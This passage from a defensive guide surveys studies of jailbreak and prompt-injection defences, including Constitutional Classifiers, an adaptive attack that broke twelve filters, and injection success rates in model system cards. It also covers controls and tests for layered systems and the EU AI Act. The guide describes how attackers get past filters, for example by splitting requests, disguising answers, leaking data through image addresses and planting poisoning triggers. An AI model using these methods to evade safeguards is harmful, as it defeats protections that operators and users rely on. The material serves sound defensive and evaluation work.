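Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from smaller language models, with a longer list of harmless content. This version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the jailbreak success rate per attempt from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and by more on questions about chemistry. The filters added 23.7% to the computation.

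These results come from two different systems. People attacked the version that refused too much, while the usable version was tested only with automated attacks. The 2025 experiments therefore didn't show that one filter could both resist human attackers and be tolerable for users.

### Judging the question and answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later versions with people as well. They first found two weaknesses in the older design. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and the input filter would fail to recognise it. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the output filter, which couldn't see the question.

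Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32.3%. The large gap suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the question. It needed about 50% more computation than the two filters. To reduce that computation, the engineers added a smaller filter that examines all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In this version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. Frequent false alarms from the smaller filter are acceptable because they lead only to a second check.

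The final version's first check is a linear probe that reads activations the main model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe scores each token. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous later, an ordinary loss would train the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead put the most weight on the tokens with the highest harm scores, so a low score for the opening adds almost nothing to the loss. They also average the scores over 16 tokens to prevent a single odd word from causing the exchange to be flagged.

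About 5.5% of traffic went on to the second check, where the system combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

The probe and the classifier worked better together than alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it drew out answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

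| System | Computation added (older filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

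The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few weaknesses. At the older filters' rate, they would have found about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The filter systems they attacked also protected different main models, which makes the comparison less certain.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, but that result depends on who was trying. The paid volunteers didn't find one for the third system in the table either, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools.

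Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The older filters in Cunningham's comparison refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design. Some of the refused exchanges may have been real attacks. At 0.05%, a service with ten million exchanges a day would refuse about 5,000 of them, which may be acceptable if most of its users never ask about dangerous chemistry.

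### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Prompt injections are harder to filter than questions about weapons, because an injected instruction may concern something as ordinary as a calendar entry. Meta's PromptGuard, which anyone can download, is a typical open filter. It is a small text classifier, with 86 million parameters in one version, fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. It can check a retrieved page or message before the main model reads it.

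Nasr and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked PromptGuard and eleven other defences in a study they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tested many of the defences on different benchmarks, so the figures don't show which defence is best.

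All three defences that rely on training failed. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, had an attack success rate of 100%. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case tested, and Meta SecAlign failed in 96% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues liken these failures to those of image classifiers trained against a fixed set of weak attacks.

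The filters did little better. The table gives their results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, again as shares of scenarios:

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 58.8% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39.2% | 15% | 90% |
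| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% |

PromptGuard barely affected the agent's work but stopped few attacks. PIGuard, another open filter, stopped every fixed attack and more of the adaptive ones, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant filters would keep their advantage if tuned to a tolerable false-positive rate. Many successful injections looked like normal business text, so a filter that blocked them would also have to block much harmless text.

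Two other defences use a hidden check at run time. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an instruction in the data. Attacks on a Llama model with this defence succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about it and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Data Sentinel checks whether a piece of text distracts a model from repeating a secret word, and it failed in every case. The remaining three defences change only the wording around the input, and attacks succeeded against them at least 95% of the time in the main tests.

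People were better attackers than the programs. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare people with the automated search, which succeeded in 69%. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

The study tested whether determined attackers can break a defence, but did not try to measure how much effort this takes. Its automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score and try up to 800 times per scenario. An operator can hide the score and watch for repeated attempts, but would have little time to react because the median number of attempts needed to break a defence was often between 13 and 100.

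Nasr and colleagues still consider filters "a useful—but limited—component" of a wider defence, because they are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The attacks also got past several filters of the same kind used together.

### Where training helps and where filters help

The failure of these injection filters is compatible with the better results of Constitutional Classifiers. A jailbreak for weapons information has to produce weapons information, so a filter that sees both the question and the answer can check for it. An injection succeeds if the agent takes one action that its user didn't want, and that action may be harmless in other circumstances. Anthropic's filters are also much larger than PromptGuard, and their tests counted a strategy as successful only if it worked on most of eight questions. Counting each answer separately would have given the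 attackers more successes.

Filters can block far more attempts to get forbidden content than refusal training does. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' prompts against several versions of one system. The attack success rate per prompt was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input filter added and 0.5% with input and output filters. The first two figures are low because testers had often softened their questions to get past the filters, which left less forbidden content for the refusal-trained model to recognise.

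A model trained to resist prompt injection can summarise a web page while ignoring a hostile sentence in it, an advantage that the success rates don't measure. A filter that blocks the page also withholds everything else on it, which helps explain why agents with strict filters completed so few tasks. A filter could remove only the suspicious passage, but on AgentDojo the Protect AI Detector sometimes mistook harmless information for an attack and removed it.

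The choice also depends on who controls the model. A customer of a hosted model can filter its text but can't use a probe, which needs the model's activations. When a new attack appears, replacing a filter is easier than retraining the model, because retraining requires new tests of everything else the model does.

### Success rates with and without safeguards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Some cards report how often prompt injection succeeds against the model alone and how often with added safeguards switched on, so readers can see how much the safeguards help.

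Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, with an internal attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. The rate is the share of all attacks that succeeded. For later models, VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and an earlier report by VentureBeat give figures from Anthropic's system cards:

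| Model and use | Attempts behind the rate | Model alone | With safeguards | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 1 (average over up to 100 per environment) | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic's internal test |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% | Anthropic's system card, February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% | Anthropic's system card, May 2026 |

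The rows come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have used stronger attacks. Both later results are for models that reasoned at length before acting. With this reasoning turned off and the safeguards on, no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of 129 browser environments.

Safeguards reduced the attack success rate by 98% for Opus 4.8 but by only about a quarter for Opus 4.6. The number of attempts could account for much of this difference. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time, slightly more than the 57.1% for Opus 4.6.

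Without safeguards, a single attempt on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The second figure would have been close to 100% if every attempt had had the same chance of success, so some attacks or tasks must have been much harder than others. The setting also matters, since the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, again without safeguards.

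Safeguards can improve faster than the model they protect. Anthropic's original safeguards for the browser extension reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones brought it down to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also cut the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0%, so in this test customers using it were better protected than those using Opus 4.5 with the original safeguards.

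Several developers test newer models with a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. It estimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds in a given number of attempts, averaged over many scenarios. OpenAI reports 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures show progress between models, but not how much of it came from the safeguards.

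Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives lower Gray Swan figures for Claude Opus 5: 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in that comparison but 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two tests must have differed in their attacks or settings. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are therefore not directly comparable.

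OpenAI's comparison used 1,810 selected attacks from competitions held earlier in 2026. Attackers who could work against Astra directly could probably succeed more often, given how much adaptation raised success rates in Nasr and colleagues' study. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most striking result for Opus 5, no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Attackers who adapted to Opus 5 could probably improve on that too. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the same attacker would probably succeed in less than 2.3% of similar scenarios.

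## Choosing and combining controls

Choosing controls begins with the organization's access to the model, which limits the controls it can use. The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes between using a hosted model, running a model supplied by someone else, and training or adapting one. A company that runs a downloaded model has the parameters, so it can scan for triggers, prune and retrain the model, or attach a probe. It also has to check the model files, isolate the server and install patches, which the supplier of a hosted model does for its customers.

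| Position | Engineering controls available | Filters available | What to ask the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | All | All, including probes | Where any purchased data came from |
| Runs or fine-tunes a downloaded model | Screening of fine-tuning data, scans, repair, adversarial training | All, including probes | Origin of the original data, attack tests of the model |
| Fine-tunes a hosted model | Provenance and screening of its own examples | Filters on inputs and outputs | The same, plus tests repeated after fine-tuning |
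| Rents a hosted model | Control over its own retrieved documents | Filters on inputs and outputs | Evidence for everything else |

One product may occupy several rows. In the Exchange's example, a request passes through a hosted general-purpose model, a classifier the company runs itself, and a fine-tuned embedding model. The Exchange recommends recording responsibilities for each component instead of giving the whole product one label.

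A team can then work in this order:

1. For each component, write down the worst outcome an attacker could cause and what the attacker can reach.
2. Remove every permission that the task doesn't need.
3. Apply the available engineering controls, starting with the origin of the data.
4. Add filters for the attacks that remain, and set their thresholds on ordinary traffic.
5. Attack each layer separately, then the whole system.
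6. Record the remaining risk, the person who accepts it and the changes that will require a new test.

Permissions come early because removing one often takes little work and also helps against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Comparing the two groups

| | Data and model engineering | Input and output filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | A training run and a full retest | Often short, because the model stays as it is |
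| Update after a new attack | Another training run and retest | A new rule or a retrained filter |
| Running cost | Often none, but high if many models vote | Computation on every input, and people to review alarms |
| Harm to ordinary use | Lower accuracy, which users may not notice | Wrongly blocked inputs, which users do notice |
| When the control fails | No alarm, and every copy of the model has the fault | The attack reaches the model, though a log may record it |

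For most teams, the main advantage of a filter is the speed of updates, because a new rule can block a new attack the same day. This matters less for a small classifier, which may retrain overnight. A filter that uses a language model to double-check every page can also cost more than the defence it replaces.

Filters can also crash or time out. The team must decide in advance whether inputs then pass unchecked or wait. A payment system might hold them, while an office assistant could keep answering questions but stop opening outside documents. Testers should switch the filter off to see what happens.

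### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an attack beats the model 10% of the time and gets past the filter 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of attacks. If every attack that gets past the filter also beats the model, both fail in 5%. The two separate rates can't show where between 0.5% and 5% the true figure lies. For that, testers need the filter's miss rate on the attacks that beat the model:

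P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses | model fails)

They can measure it by running every attack against both layers and counting the four possible results. Here is an invented example with 1,000 attacks:

| | Filter flags the attack | Filter misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model resists | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Model fails | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The model still fails on 10% of attacks and the filter on 5%, but both fail on 3%, six times the 0.5% expected if their failures were independent. The filter therefore misses 30% of the attacks that beat the model. This estimate comes from only 100 such attacks, so the true value could be anywhere from about 22% to 40%.

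Testers can't get these counts from logs of normal operation, because a blocked input never reaches the model. They need a copy of the system in which the filter records its decisions but lets every input through.

Even the 5% ceiling applies only to the attacks tested. An attacker who knows about both layers will search for inputs that get past both, and each layer may do worse on those. A detector network added little protection when Carlini and Wagner attacked it together with the classifier. The team should therefore report the result of an attack designed against the complete system and use the table to find out why the attack succeeded.

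Layers that examine different things, like Anthropic's probe and text classifier, are less likely to fail together than several filters of the same kind. Each extra filter adds false alarms, so two filters that each flag 1% of harmless inputs can together flag up to 2%.

Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker succeeds at least once about 39% of the time at 0.5% per attempt, and about 95% of the time at 3%. Acting on alarms can reduce this. In the example, the filter flags 95% of attacks, so if the operator closes an account at its first flag, the chance that the account gets an attack through before then is

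0.03 / (0.03 + 0.95) ≈ 3%

An attacker would need about 33 accounts for each success. But if the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, an honest customer who sends 100 inputs would have about a 63% chance of losing their account under the same rule. A workable rule has to tolerate a few flags, which also gives the attacker a few more attempts.

### Limiting what the model may do

Resistant models and filters can both fail on the same input, and neither limits the damage afterwards. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* advises treating a model's output as untrusted if the training data or the model is untrusted. Few companies can vouch for all the data used to train a large language model, so for most of them this means treating every output as untrusted.

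Suppose a company's invoice assistant receives 1,000 hostile documents a year, and 0.5% of them, or five, get past both the model and the filter. If each can trigger a payment of €50,000, the company could lose €250,000. Halving the attack success rate would save €125,000, while capping each payment at €500 would save €247,500, provided there is also a daily cap, since one successful attack could otherwise trigger hundreds of small payments.

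The payment software has to enforce the cap. An attacker can try to make the model ignore a cap that is written only in its prompt, but payment software that enforces the cap will reject a larger sum whatever the model outputs.

Permissions can also stop an attack by removing one of the conditions it needs. To steal data through an assistant, an attacker must get hostile text into it, and the assistant must have access to private data and a way to send them out. An assistant that reads outside emails and private contracts is much safer if it can't send anything. Engineers also have to look for less obvious ways to send data. If the assistant's answer can include an image from any web address, the assistant can leak a contract number by putting it in that address.

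The team should reserve human approval for the few actions that could do serious harm, because people who approve 200 requests a day will probably stop reading them. The approval screen should show the recipient, the amount and the attachments as the software will send them, since an attacker who controls the model may also control its description of the action.

### A malware classifier that retrains weekly

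A security company labels the files its customers submit and retrains its malware classifier on them every week. Some of those customers may be attackers. The company manages the data, the training and the running system, so it can use both groups of controls.

An attacker can poison this classifier even if every label is correct. The attacker submits hundreds of harmless programs that contain the same odd string, and the company labels them harmless. The model may then learn to associate the string with harmless files and let through malware that contains it.

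The company can cap the number of files that one account contributes. With a cap of 20, an attacker who wants 1,000 files in the training set needs 50 accounts. The cap has to cover the whole training set, because with a weekly cap of 20, one account could contribute 1,000 files in 50 weeks.

Deep Partition Aggregation, the vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, may suit this task because the models are small and there are only two classes. The company could assign files to models by account, so that each account's files reach only one model. If 100 models then voted 90 to 10, about 40 malicious accounts could not change the answer, however many files each sent. This follows from Levine and Feizi's reasoning. The company would still have to measure the loss of accuracy.

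The company can also hold new files back for a few weeks, so that later evidence can correct a wrong label before training. Adversarial training should use edits that leave a malicious program working. At run time, the company can strip unused bytes before classifying a file, watch for series of near-identical submissions, and run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated machine where software monitors what they do. A block list can stop newly discovered malware until the next model is ready.

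Sabotage poisoning could also make the classifier flag an essential system file. The product should therefore quarantine files instead of deleting them, and each new model should go to a small group of customers first.

Before each release, engineers can insert strings that have recently become common in harmless submissions into known malware and check whether detection drops. They should also try to plant a backdoor in a test copy of the system through the normal submission process. When testing evasion, they need to confirm that the altered malware still runs, since a broken program that passes isn't a successful attack. They should also count how often the same file evades both the classifier and the sandbox.

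Some attacks can still get past these controls. An attacker with many old accounts can stay below every cap, and a trigger made of common strings may escape the release test. Some malware does nothing harmful when it detects a sandbox, and if its author also edits the file to evade the classifier, both the sandbox and the classifier will miss it.

### An assistant that reads outside documents

A purchasing department uses a hosted language model to read suppliers' emails and PDFs, look up old contracts and draft replies. The department can ask the model's provider for prompt-injection test results with and without safeguards, at a stated number of attack attempts, and for notice before the model changes.

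The most important controls limit the assistant's permissions. It may read only the contracts of the supplier whose message it is handling, and it may draft replies but not send them. The mail program fills in the recipient from the original conversation. One filter checks each document for injected instructions and removes suspicious passages instead of discarding the whole file. A second filter searches drafts for other suppliers' names and prices. The software does not load images or links from addresses in the assistant's answers.

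Testers put hostile instructions everywhere a document can contain text, including comments, file names and white text on a white background. They define a successful attack as something they can count, such as a rival's price appearing in a draft. Both people and programs should attack the full system, adapting after each reply. The team should record all the forbidden actions the model attempts, not only those that succeed, because a good permission limit could block the actions and hide the fact that the model is getting worse. The team should also measure how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes with the filters on.

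A supplier can still write a document that exaggerates its product's quality or falsely claims that a rival has recalled a product. The assistant has to use what suppliers write, so limiting its permissions can't prevent a misleading summary. The department can display the original passage beside each claim and check the facts behind large orders, but an employee may still send a draft without reading it.

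### Evidence for an assessor

Yes-or-no checks are a start. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance aid for the EU AI Act, asks whether a system has documented error rates and whether its provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could tick both boxes after testing only attacks that the control already stops. An assessor should also ask for these:

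| Evidence | What to check |
|---|---|
| List of components | Somebody is responsible for each one, and the list shows where the supplier gave no evidence |
| Data records | The team can trace a randomly chosen training record to its source, and a model to its data |
| Threat model | The team wrote down the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget before the test |
| Attack results | They include raw counts, attempts per goal, and an attack designed against the complete system |
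| Results on ordinary use | False-positive rate and completed tasks come from the thresholds now in use |
| Overlap of layers | Both verdicts are on record for every attack |
| Permissions | The software refuses when the assessor tries a forbidden action |
| Recovery | The team can restore an earlier model and knows how long this takes |
| Remaining risk | A named person accepted it, and the last test is more recent than the last change |

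If the assessor has time for only one test of their own, trying the forbidden action is a good choice. It takes minutes and doesn't depend on how skilful the provider's attackers were.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires some of this work for high-risk systems. Paragraph 5 of the Act's *Article 15* calls for technical solutions that include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the paragraph sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider has to justify its own target.

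*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

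Makers of image generators face an earlier deadline of 2 December 2026, when the amended Act begins to ban systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and lack adequate safeguards. The Regulation lists possible safeguards from both groups of controls, from data cleaning and refusal training to prompt guardrails and content filters. To count as adequate, safeguards must demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways. Without jailbreak tests, a provider will therefore find it hard to show that its safeguards are adequate.

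The classifier and the assistant described above are probably not high-risk, although an assistant that ranked job applicants would be. The Act isn't a full list of a company's risks. OWASP AI Exchange points out that the Act doesn't cover the protection of company secrets, and these could be the most serious thing the purchasing assistant leaks.

### Three standards in late 2026

The standard written for Article 15(5) is still a draft, prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to their national members for comment in May. The German comment period closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft may still change and, according to its cover, should not be called a European Standard, so a supplier can't yet claim to be certified to it. Buyers should check whether a final version has appeared.

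Its structure is already useful for planning. It groups measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion under the Act's five verbs, and for model poisoning it explains that "control" means limiting the attack's impact. It has separate clauses on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. Providers may replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable if they justify the alternative in their technical documentation.

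ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), is an international guide for organizations of any size that develop or use AI. It describes threats and ways to detect and mitigate them. A catalogue entry lists its publication date as 14 October 2026. The guide's stated aim is to provide information, so a supplier's claim to follow it does not replace test results. The OWASP AI Exchange contributed 70 pages to this guide and 70 to prEN 18282, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

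ETSI, another European standards body, has finished its standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. Its 13 principles range from secure design to the disposal of data and models, and include testing, monitoring, and documentation of data and prompts. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess a system against them. Assessors who need published requirements now can start with these two documents, but they will still have to set the attack tests and pass marks for each system.
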